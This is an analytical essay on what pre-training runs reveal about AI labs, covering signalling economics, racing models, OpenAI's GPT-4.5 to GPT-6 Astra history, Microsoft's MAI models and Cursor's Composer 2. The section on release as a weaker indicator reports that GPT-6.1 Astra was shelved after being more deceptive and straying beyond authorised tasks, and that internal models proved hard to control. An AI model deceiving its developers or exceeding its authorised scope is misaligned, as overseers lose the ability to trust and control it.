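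The part of the argument that still holds concerns costs. Suppose each unit of capacity costs r to install and each unit of output costs w to make. A newcomer pays r + w for every unit. The established firm has already paid r, so it pays only w up to its installed capacity and will produce more than it would if it still had to pay r. Capacity beyond what it would use when competing with the newcomer does not deter entry.

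For a lab that already owns its chips, the remaining cost of a run, w, is mostly electricity. Going by the estimates for MAI-Base-2, an owner with no other use for its chips could train for about a tenth of what a renter pays, or less. But if the lab can rent its chips out, every run costs it the rent it gives up, and most of the advantage disappears. So owning chips commits a lab to training only to the extent that it can't rent them out.

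It is doubtful how well sunk costs keep newcomers out in practice. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, a study of 31 chemical products, found more producers where sunk costs were high relative to variable costs, after controlling for market size and the cost of entry. That fits barriers to exit, where firms that have already paid stay on, better than it fits deterrence. Chemicals are very different from language models, but the finding suggests that a lab's sunk spending is stronger evidence that the lab will stay than that others will stay out.

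Fixed costs that a firm can avoid by leaving the market can even help a newcomer. Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* adds such costs to Dixit's model and shows that a newcomer can then commit to so much capacity that the established firm prefers to leave. Labs that mostly rent their compute are more exposed to this than labs that own it, unless their contracts bind them for years.

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished signals that sink costs, which the sender pays whatever happens next, from signals that tie hands, which cost the sender only if it backs down. Chip time already used is a sunk cost. A purchase commitment, meaning a contract to buy or rent computing capacity in later years, ties the lab's hands, because it becomes a burden mainly if the lab stops needing the capacity. The commitment is therefore better evidence of intent than a finished run, provided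 the lab can't cancel it cheaply or pass the capacity on.

### Why the bill grows with the market

A lab can also fund a very large run simply because it must spend that much to stay in business. Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), distinguished sunk costs set by technology from those that firms choose as they compete. Suppose entering a market costs 100 and the firms in it share a profit pool of 400 equally. Four firms can cover their costs. If the pool grows to 4,000 and entry still costs 100, forty can. But if most buyers choose the best product, and spending more makes a product better, each firm has a reason to outspend the others. If this raises the cost of competing to 1,000, the larger pool still supports only four firms.

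In *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, Robinson and Chiang (1996) tested Sutton's predictions on advertising and research spending and found support for most of them. Where firms chose their sunk costs, the lowest observed concentration was higher and fell more slowly as markets grew.

Pre-training looks like a chosen sunk cost of this type. Training costs have grown several-fold a year while the market for AI has expanded, and the number of frontier labs has stayed small. If that is right, the size of a run reflects the size of the market more than the quality of the lab. Spence similarly argued that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily and it may stop being a signal. An assessor might then learn more when a lab fails to match its rivals' spending than when it keeps up, although OpenAI's smaller run for GPT-5 shows that a single small run doesn't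 mean retreat.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In such a market, a lab's willingness to pay for a run is not even evidence that the lab expects to profit from it.

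### What outsiders can see and what a lab can get back

An investment can change a rival's decision only if the rival sees it before deciding. Ellison's *Strategic Investment* presents the standard model as a three-stage game: one firm invests, a second firm sees the investment and decides whether to enter, and then they compete. If the second firm never sees the investment, the first has no reason to consider its effect on entry, which is the benchmark case in related slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

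Pre-training runs are hard for rivals to observe while they are under way. Outsiders can often detect a cluster from satellite images and its power supply, but they can't see whether its GPUs are pre-training a model, serving customers or running thousands of small experiments. If the lab describes the run at all, it usually does so when it releases the model, months after a rival would have had to respond. So a run mostly can't deter anyone before it finishes, unless the lab announces it or somebody leaks it.

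The chip time a run has used is entirely sunk, and nobody will buy a failed model for what it cost. But this is a small part of the money involved, and outsiders can't see it. For MAI-Base-2, the estimated chip value and electricity used up came to less than a twentieth of the cluster's purchase price. Outsiders can see the cluster, but a disappointed lab can rent it out, as SpaceX does by renting Colossus capacity to Anthropic. A new data centre therefore doesn't prove that a lab is committed to building models.

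Reselling chips works when one lab fails while others are short of them, but it works badly when demand falls for everybody. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models the second case. AI hardware is specialised, so firms that have to sell in a bust find few buyers, and their losses grow with their debt. A cluster is therefore a stronger commitment than its resale price in good times would suggest, especially for a lab that borrowed to buy it. This is evidence of how much the owner could lose, but much weaker evidence of whether it can train models.

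### Investors, recruits and customers

What an observer should infer from a run depends on what else they can see. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) extends Spence's signaling theory to a market where some buyers have better direct information than others. Audiences for a training run differ widely in how much they can check for themselves, and those who can check less have to rely more on signals like spending.

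Large investors have the best view of a lab's finances. They can ask for accounts, supplier contracts and the split between research and serving customers, and a stock market listing makes some of this public, as it did for MiniMax and Z.ai. They are less able to judge skill, and high spending doesn't prove it. The BIS working paper models the AI boom as a contest for a few dominant positions, in which each firm commits early to get a head start. Calibrated to company accounts and disclosed deals, the model implies investment of about 1.5 times the efficient level, and around three times where demand responds less to price. Fortune (2026) reports a similar warning in the bank's annual report, which links the problem to the perception that only a handful of companies will end up dominating. If every large company spends because it fears being left out, the spending reflects their shared beliefs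 about the market and is very weak evidence of which of them will win.

AI researchers change employers and talk to former colleagues, so a recruit may hear that a run went badly long before investors or the public do. For recruits, a big run is useful mainly as evidence about working conditions. The lab evidently has chips, but nobody else can use them while the run lasts. Recruits who hope to run their own experiments should care more about the compute left for each researcher than about the size of the flagship run. Those who want to work on the largest models would presumably care more about the run's size.

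Customers have the least need to infer a lab's skill from a run, because they can try the model on their own work. They can't test whether the lab will still be improving it in three years, which matters to a company that builds its software around one model. A new base model is moderately good evidence that it will, since a lab planning to leave the business would be unlikely to start one. A long purchase commitment by the lab is better evidence, if the customer can learn its terms. Even then, the lab may stay in the business but withdraw the model the customer uses.

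### Rivals: deterrence or provocation

Rivals can judge technical claims better than anyone. A visible run may persuade a weaker competitor to give up or a close one to speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a related case, in which a lab publishes verified evidence of a dangerous capability. Because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, the warning is also some evidence of progress. In the model, this makes hurrying more valuable to a rival that can still catch up, but discourages a rival if the lead is insurmountable.

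Ding gives an example in which a rival lab gains 10 from speeding up if the other lab has made a breakthrough and nothing if it hasn't. Once the danger is confirmed, the rival also loses 6 by speeding up, so it is worth doing if the chance of a breakthrough is at least 60%. Of the labs with a dangerous finding, 70% have made a breakthrough. The labs with a breakthrough lose more if a rival chases them, so only 18% of them publish a warning, compared with 28% of the labs without one. As a result, exactly 60% of published warnings come from labs with a breakthrough. The rival is then indifferent between speeding up and not, and it speeds up after about 61% of warnings.

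If training runs work like safety warnings, a lab's own announcement of a run is weaker evidence of a lead than the same fact discovered by someone else. A quiet lab might be hiding a lead or have nothing to show. The comparison is loose, because a lab that needs funding has reasons to publicise a run that don't apply to a safety warning.

There is some evidence of provocation. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But Ding finds that the public record can't establish whether Anthropic's disclosure of its Mythos model in April 2026 changed OpenAI's release schedule.

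Experiments support the same conclusion as the Navier–Stokes episode. In a game designed by Domingos and Han, two players act as AI companies. Each round, they choose either safe development, which moves them forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 but adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeated the game with language models, the race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, and the leader takes a prize. The main result of the original study, from July 2026, is in its title: *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Players don't face a billion-dollar cost, so the game probably makes chasing look more attractive than it is for a real lab.

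Rivals may also respond by waiting. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a first-mover advantage can push firms to deploy too early, but that firms may instead hold back and learn from a competitor's experiment at the competitor's expense. A lab that sees a rival invest very heavily in a new design could reasonably wait to see whether the design works.

There is less support for the idea that large runs deter competitors. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a newcomer enters only if it would win the customer and its operating profit would exceed the cost of entry. The incumbent can prevent entry by charging a low fee or by keeping its model less open, but only the second lets it keep charging a monopoly price. A lab that wants to deter newcomers with a large run has to let them know about it, and the details that would make the run convincing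 could also help them. A large run probably does discourage start-ups that could never raise the money. Among the leading labs, whose models are close to one another, it seems more likely to provoke rivals than to deter them.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two firms would hold back instead of racing. Each chooses how fast to advance its capabilities, while safety measures improve at a fixed, slower rate. Once the more advanced firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the strategies studied. If it is high, the firms hold back. In between, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects of the other, so a conspicuous new run could presumably make racing more likely.

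Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose internal progress becomes visible only after a delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, so hiding runs makes restraint harder to sustain. After Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing the frontier, the heads of several other American AI companies voiced support. Their rivals have little way to check such statements against training runs they can't observe.

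### Governments

Governments can require labs to disclose information that other audiences have to guess. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission. MAI-Base-2 would exceed that threshold, based on the estimate of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Compute is a poor measure of quality, but because notification is mandatory, labs can't choose to report only the runs they want to publicise.

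Governments may also read a run as a sign of national strength, which can alarm foreign governments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts Fearon's signalling games to two states, one of which may soon gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI. In Fearon's games, a state makes a sacrifice to show that it would fight. Here, the state that may gain the advantage makes a sacrifice to show that it would not exploit it, because the other state might otherwise attack first. A very large training run does not provide that reassurance, even if it reassures investors about a lab's resolve.

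## Judging reports of finished and failed runs

A lab's record of finished models is better evidence of its skill than its spending is, but outsiders first have to find out which runs finished and how they turned out. Most of what they hear comes from interested parties. Labs publicise their successes and seldom admit failures, and their rivals, suppliers and the analysts who cover them have reasons to make a run sound better or worse than it was.

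### Five kinds of evidence, weakest first

An announcement that a run has started is the least informative kind of report. It shows that the lab had chips and a plan at the time. The lab can later stop the run, shrink it or rename it, and outsiders who know only a code name may never find out.

News that pre-training has finished is slightly more informative, because it means the money lasted and the cluster and software kept working, but it doesn't show that the model is good.

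Published scores for the base model are more informative. Its loss on test text shows how much the run improved on the lab's earlier ones, before any post-training. But the lab chooses the text and when to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the test without access to the model.

Once a lab releases a model, anyone can test it. But the results depend on post-training as well as pre-training, so they can make the base model seem better or worse than it is.

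Wide use over many months is the strongest evidence that a training run succeeded. Serving a model takes chips every day, and a lab that is short of them won't keep serving a large model for long if a smaller one would satisfy the same customers. But models that are cheap to run also tend to be widely used, and the popularity of a small model is weak evidence of whether the lab can train a large one. An assessor therefore needs to know both that customers use the model widely and that it is built on a new, large base model.

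### GPT-4.5 and the smaller GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as its largest model so far, but did not give its size. The middle of Epoch AI's estimates for the training cluster implies that the run used roughly 1 to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming 15% to 35% utilisation. That is five to eleven times the usual estimate for GPT-4.

OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o, its main model at the time. It withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people saw the model as a disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the magazine he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model.

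OpenAI released GPT-4.5, but the model didn't gain lasting wide use. It failed as a product, but it's less clear that the pre-training failed, since the run may have gone just as forecast from the scaling ladder. Ten times the compute lowers loss only modestly, and OpenAI released the model without the reasoning-focused reinforcement learning that was making smaller models better at code.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025, probably with less training compute, because new reinforcement learning methods could replace much of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's round numbers, the new methods could cut the pre-training needed for the same performance from $200 million to $20 million, with post-training spending unchanged at $2 million, though the saving varies between benchmarks.

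OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5, but according to Epoch AI, it had neither the time nor the compute. Reinforcement learning requires a lot of experimenting, and each experiment takes more time and compute with a large model, because the model has to generate all the attempts that are graded in training. Writing the tasks also takes time. Meanwhile, Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding, and people had been expecting something called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5.

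### SemiAnalysis's statement about OpenAI

In November 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) judged OpenAI's skill by this history in a much-repeated sentence. They wrote in *TPUv7*, an article for the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI's leading researchers had not "completed a successful full-scale pre-training run that was broadly deployed" since GPT-4o in May 2024. They meant a run for a new frontier model.

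OpenAI completed and released GPT-4.5, so the statement is true only because of the qualifiers "successful" and "broadly deployed". "Full-scale" also excludes any smaller runs behind cheaper products. With these qualifiers, the statement is probably right. It is consistent with loss figures that OpenAI published a year later, which show that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, predicted the company's code about as well as GPT-4 had.

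Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI Runs Back to Scaling Laws* soon dropped the qualifiers, reporting SemiAnalysis as finding that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale run for any next-generation model since GPT-4o. Without them, the claim wrongly implies that OpenAI never trained GPT-4.5, which it released after GPT-4o.

Patel and colleagues offer no data or source for the sentence and don't discuss other reasons for the gap. They argue that Google's TPUs now rival Nvidia's GPUs, and use OpenAI as a contrast to show that Google's chips had cleared a technical hurdle. This is a poor argument about chips, since OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on Nvidia hardware.

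SemiAnalysis also sells forecasts to investors. In the article, it reminds readers that paying subscribers heard early about the surge in TPU orders, and it gives a sales address. The firm gains from reporting a dramatic gap between Google and OpenAI, though it loses customers if it is often wrong.

SemiAnalysis did change its view of OpenAI as the evidence changed. In the firm's *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (April 2026) wrote that GPT-5.5 had reached the frontier and was OpenAI's first scale-up in pre-training since "the failed GPT-4.5". They admitted that SemiAnalysis is known for promoting Claude and that OpenAI had given them early access to GPT-5.5, so they had reasons to lean either way.

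### Gemini 3 and the alarm at OpenAI

Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs and released it the same month that Patel and colleagues published their article. The model took first place on nearly all benchmarks, according to The Decoder. The Information attributed its quality specifically to better pre-training, which it said many researchers consider the key to generalisation, or how well a model handles subjects outside its training data.

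Gemini 3 is good evidence that pre-training could still yield large gains, at a time when many people thought it had stalled. But it is weak evidence about scale, because better data or a better recipe could also have produced the gains. Some of the benchmark lead also came from post-training. Kan and colleagues report that in 2025 Google budgeted at least $100 million for science and mathematics questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam, on which Gemini 3 Pro then scored far higher than earlier models.

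The most persuasive testimony about Google's pre-training comes from a rival, OpenAI. In an internal memo that The Information obtained, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that Google had been doing excellent work, especially in pre-training. He expected "temporary economic headwinds" and warned that the vibes would "be rough for a bit". Altman may have exaggerated the threat to motivate his staff, but he had little reason to credit Google with a particular skill it lacked.

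The same reporting, as The Decoder relays it, described trouble inside OpenAI. During work on GPT-5, optimisations that had helped smaller models stopped working as the model grew, which is the kind of problem a scaling ladder exists to catch. OpenAI was developing a model code-named Shallotpeat partly to fix bugs in its pre-training. (Shallots grow badly in peat, and The Decoder takes the name as a joke about poor soil.)

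Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a milder public account on a podcast, saying that after two years of focusing on reasoning, the company had "lost a little bit of muscle" in other areas. According to Analytics India Magazine, those areas included post-training as well as pre-training. Chen also rejected the idea that scaling was dead and said OpenAI was already training "much stronger models".

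In early December, The Information reported that Chen had told colleagues that another model, Garlic, was doing well against Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in OpenAI's own tests of coding and reasoning. The outlet thought Garlic might be released as GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. Altman had meanwhile declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, delaying work on advertising and shopping.

At the end of 2025, an assessor had two code names, a promise from an executive and some favourable internal scores that outsiders could not check. All of this evidence belongs near the bottom of the ranking. It is still unclear which product, if any, came from Shallotpeat. Kan and colleagues say that Garlic "doesn't count" as a scale-up. If Garlic did become GPT-5.2, the loss figures support this view. Even so, a smaller model that matched GPT-4's loss would have been an advance in efficiency.

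### What lies behind GPT-5.5 and Astra

The third code name, Spud, led to a product that outsiders can identify. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that Spud was "a new base" and a new pre-training run, which drew on perhaps two years of research. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the first model built on Spud, on 23 April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* (2026) reported that it was going to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers. It cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-5.4 but a small fraction of GPT-4.5's. So by spring 2026 OpenAI had a new base model in wide use, which closed the gap that Patel and colleagues described.

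OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) doesn't mention a new base model and says only that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 "with" Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, describes the training data in general terms and gives no run size. Nvidia and OpenAI both described training the model on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. According to Kan and colleagues, only reinforcement learning took place there, and it never reached that scale. "Trained on" can refer to any stage of training, so a cluster's size doesn't reveal the size of the pre-training run.

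The rough guess of 10^26 FLOP for Spud, which is based on Suleyman's boast, is no bigger than the estimate for GPT-4.5. Both numbers could be off by a factor of two or more. Still, they suggest that OpenAI returned to its 2025 scale with a better training recipe, added reinforcement learning, and newer chips that could run the finished model cheaply.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI described the model as the product of its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra was a new pre-training run. Brockman declined to discuss the model's internals and repeated the number of GPUs.

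Several clues make a new base model likely:

- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".
- The model's system card lists improvements that begin with the composition of the pre-training data, which OpenAI could hardly have changed without training again.
- Astra's price is $10 for input and $50 for output, well above GPT-5.5's, as one would expect of a larger model.
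- The loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen much faster since February 2026.

GPT-5.5 is a reason not to assume that the 100,000 GPUs did the pre-training. If they did, and ran for three months at the 20% utilisation Microsoft measured on similar chips, the run would have taken about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, several times as much as Spud's. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated the GPU figure in public, in reply to the head of Crusoe. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the two men's companies had sold the chips and built the site. Suppliers know how many chips they delivered, but they aren't independent witnesses to what OpenAI did with them.

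There seems to be no public confirmation that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has another new base model. The version number is not a reliable sign either way, since OpenAI introduced Spud under a number that looked like a minor update.

| Model | New base model? | Furthest stage the public has seen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Yes, OpenAI's largest at the time | Release, then withdrawal from the developer service |
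| GPT-5, August 2025 | Probably not a larger one | Wide use |
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | Probably, size unknown | Wide use |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Yes, perhaps the size of GPT-4.5 | Wide use |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Probably, and larger | Wide use after a limited start |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Shelved before release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Unknown | Release |

### Inability or choice

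OpenAI may have chosen the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.5. On this view, it could have done a much larger run in 2025 and was right not to.

Each whole-number GPT model had used about 100 times the compute of the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that such a run would have taken about half of them for three months. Three months looks optimistic, because 250,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation would need more than four. Transformer also cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving customers, which means the run would have used almost nine tenths of the compute left for research. OpenAI probably also had no single site big enough for the run, and spreading it over several data centres would have made it less efficient.

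Reinforcement learning, meanwhile, was unusually cheap to scale up. When post-training uses a hundredth as much compute as pre-training, tripling it adds little to a lab's spending, and for a time that improved models at least as much as tripling the pre-training would have. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap in eight months. After that, scaling up post-training costs as much as scaling up pre-training, and larger base models become attractive again. A lab that allocated its chips sensibly would therefore have paused its large runs and then resumed them.

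OpenAI's later behaviour supports the idea that chips were scarce. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company didn't have enough compute for even its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Executives raising money for data centres have every reason to talk about shortages, but OpenAI also shut down Sora, its video generator, which is stronger evidence than a statement.

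Other labs' models also fit the choice account. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Grok 4 used far more and was not markedly better than its smaller rivals. On this basis, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, because new data centres would relieve the shortage. A year later, OpenAI announced its largest run.

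But scarce compute doesn't explain why optimisations stopped working as GPT-5 grew, why OpenAI needed a model that fixed bugs in its pre-training, or why Altman was concerned about Google's pre-training. Google also had to divide its chips between serving, research and training, yet it improved its base model.

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4.5 is compatible with both accounts, since the company may have withdrawn it because the model was weak or because the chips that ran it were worth more elsewhere. Hardware trouble may also have played a part. The Stratechery interviewer suggested that a difficult start with new Nvidia systems had delayed OpenAI's very large models, and Brockman agreed.

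The most plausible explanation, much like Chen's, combines choice and lost skill. OpenAI chose to concentrate on reasoning, for good reasons, and its pre-training team got worse at its job in the meantime. The choice explains why no larger run appeared in 2025, and the lost skill explains why Google pulled ahead in pre-training. In November 2025, an outsider could not have known how much each factor contributed, and the absence of a larger run was weak evidence that OpenAI could not do one. By the following autumn, OpenAI had delivered two successful models, so a permanent loss of ability was no longer a reasonable explanation.

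### Why release has become a weaker indicator

Outsiders usually see models well after training ends. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training around August 2022, but OpenAI didn't release it until March 2023, so the public judged the company by an older model for more than half a year. Even ChatGPT, which launched that November, used GPT-3.5.

That delay ended on its own, but in 2026 labs began finishing models they may never release. OpenAI had already slowed GPT-6 Astra for extra safety testing, because the model might be able to find and exploit unknown software flaws in well-protected systems. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in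 alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). It also reported that those models had been hard to control in internal tests and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

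Suppose half of a lab's large runs succeed, and it releases the models from 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. If no model appears, the chance that the run succeeded is 10%. If safety concerns lead the lab to release only half of its successes, that chance rises to 36%. If a model does appear, the chance that the run succeeded falls only from 90% to 83%. A release is therefore still good evidence of success, but a missing release is much weaker evidence of failure than before.

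A lab can also use safety as a respectable excuse for a disappointing run. OpenAI probably didn't do this with GPT-6.1 Astra, because admitting that a model did badly on alignment tests is itself embarrassing. But outsiders can't tell whether the model was also less capable than OpenAI had hoped. The Axios report may instead exaggerate a model's capability, because employees who fear a model may overrate it, and a lab that needs investors won't mind a rumour that its best work is still hidden.

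A lab's best public model sets only a lower limit on what the lab can do, and the gap between public and unreleased models may differ from lab to lab. A published base-model loss helps a little, since a lab can report it without releasing the model. The Axios account covers OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google. If Google holds back less than they do, comparing public models could overstate its relative position, but outsiders don't know whether it does.

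## Deciding whether to pre-train at all

A company can sell AI products without pre-training a model. It can pay a supplier for access to a finished model, or take a base model that another developer has published and do only the later training itself. An assessor who treats pre-training as a test of whether a company is serious will misjudge those that had good reasons to wait.

| | Pre-train a base model | Post-train someone else's | Buy access |
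|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Tens of millions of dollars for a run like MAI-Base-2, and several times that for the research around it | Mostly post-training compute | Nothing up front, then a fee per token |
| Time | Many months, longer for a new team | Weeks to months | Days |
| Control | Data, size, design and behaviour | Behaviour and specialist skills | Prompts and whatever settings the supplier offers |
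| Dependence | Chip and data suppliers | Whoever publishes the next good base model | The supplier's prices, limits and plans |
| Legal exposure | Copyright claims over training data | Licence terms, and data nobody else can inspect | Contract terms, with most of the data risk left to the supplier |

A company that buys access to a model pays more with each customer it adds, while the cost of pre-training a model doesn't depend on how many people use it (though serving them still takes chip time). The supplier may also be a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, sell coding tools and also supply models to other companies that make them. Adapting a published model is safer in one respect, because the developer can't take back a version it has already released, but it can stop publishing new ones.

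### Microsoft's three runs

Microsoft began by buying models from OpenAI. On 28 August 2025 it announced MAI-1-preview, which it had trained on about 15,000 Nvidia H100s. *MAI (Microsoft)*, on systems-analysis.ru, lists it as the company's first language model built entirely in-house. Dataconomy (2025) reported that it ranked 13th for text on LMArena, a site where people vote on which model's answer is better, behind models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft planned to use it for some text features in its Copilot assistant. So the run produced a usable model, but not one that could replace OpenAI's.

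Its next base model, MAI-Base-1, used fewer chips but more computing power. Each GB200 GPU has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so the cluster's 8,192 GB200s had the peak speed of roughly 20,000 H100s. The reasoning model built on it, MAI-Thinking-1, appeared in June 2026 and opened to the public as a preview in August.

By then Microsoft was already pre-training MAI-Base-2 on about 40,000 H100-equivalents. It announced the finished base model on 15 October as the foundation for its next generation of products. According to Le Monde Informatique, Microsoft used part of its efficiency gains to train a larger model instead of cutting its bill, which I think is better evidence of ambition than the announcement. Customers could not yet try the model, and in late November Microsoft was still training it with reinforcement learning using Rocket, its own software for the purpose, as Free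 Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently* reported.

In the meantime, Suleyman said MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819 on a common test of base models' prediction error, which OpenAI had proposed that labs report. According to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-4 scores about 0.91 on that test and OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. Suleyman put his model "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, a more modest claim than his reported boast to staff in October. The public claim is more reliable because OpenAI devised the test and can dispute the result.

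### Microsoft's reasons and how others took them

Microsoft AI gave its reasons for pre-training its own models when it introduced MAI-Thinking-1. It wants capabilities to be "learned, not inherited", meaning that it doesn't distil other companies' models, because a model that imitates a teacher stays tied to the teacher's design choices. It also wants training data it can account for, and self-sufficiency from chips to reinforcement learning software. At the company's Build conference, Suleyman called this "owning the full stack", with models and Microsoft's Maia 200 chip designed together (Microsoft AI, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026).

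Microsoft's independence is partial. It pre-trained MAI-Base-2 on Nvidia chips, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, says the company remains open to using other developers' models. Its objection to inherited capabilities applies only to other companies' models, since it distilled its own specialist models into MAI-Thinking-1. It is hard to tell how much the no-distillation rule improves the product, but the rule makes the product easier to sell to cautious companies. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, treats it as an argument aimed at procurement departments.

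The press mostly saw the programme as a bid for independence. The Stack called the June launch an explicit declaration that Microsoft would not replace its "fraught dependency" on OpenAI with a similar one on Anthropic. It pointed to costs a quarter to a half those of other frontier models, and to MAI-Code-1-Flash, which Microsoft was making the default in GitHub Copilot. But Microsoft controls that default, so wide use of the model there may not mean that users chose it.

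The Stack also said that the models carry no exposure to "billion dollar Anthropic-style settlements", a reference to copyright claims by authors. This is too strong, because the model card it quotes lists books, web pages and public code from sources that are either licensed or "publicly available", and publicly available text can still be under copyright. By pre-training its own models, Microsoft takes on a risk that a supplier would otherwise carry, but it knows what that risk is.

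Investors seem to have paid little attention to MAI-Base-2. *微软据称已完成MAI-BASE-2模型的预训练* (2026), an item on the Chinese financial portal Eastmoney, is a single sentence saying that Microsoft had reportedly finished pre-training. The lack of attention isn't surprising, because a run costing perhaps $50 million is tiny next to Microsoft's other AI spending.

### Why Cursor started from a Chinese model

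Cursor, a start-up that makes a popular AI code editor, initially did not pre-train a model from scratch. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model built from Kimi K2.5, a base model published by the Chinese lab Moonshot. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor picked Kimi after testing how well candidate models predicted its internal code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a program's state. It also considered how fast they would run. Cursor then continued Kimi's pre-training, mostly on code, and applied reinforcement learning in an environment that copied its own product.

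Cursor wanted to adapt Kimi to one job and did so very effectively, with the largest gains on its own work. On CursorBench, a set of tasks from its engineers' real coding sessions, Composer 2 scored 61.3, compared with 36.0 for Kimi, 58.2 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing bugs, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi, but Kimi scored only 65.1 in Cursor's own setup.

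Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, explained in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* why Cursor did not pre-train its own base model for it. The aim was "a model that's useful to users in the least time possible", and learning to pre-train first would have taken very long. He hoped later versions would use Cursor's own base model. He also said that Cursor had tens of thousands of GPUs while the big labs had millions, and that very large single clusters were hard to find. Reinforcement learning suits a company in that position because the chips that generate the model's attempts can be far from the chips that do the training. Cursor spread the Composer 2 work over four clusters around the world. In April 2026 Cursor said it had wanted to push its training further but was "bottlenecked by compute".

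When Cursor launched Composer 2, it didn't mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi. Moonshot employees worked it out, and a Cursor co-founder, Aman Sanger, called the omission "a miss", according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*. The same article quotes a Cursor employee's estimate that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the training. If that refers to compute, repeating Moonshot's run would have increased Cursor's own training compute by only about a third. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's share was 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, so the equivalent increase is about 18%. Using Kimi therefore mainly saved Cursor the months of experiments and failed attempts that come before a successful run.

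### Whether Cursor now has its own base model

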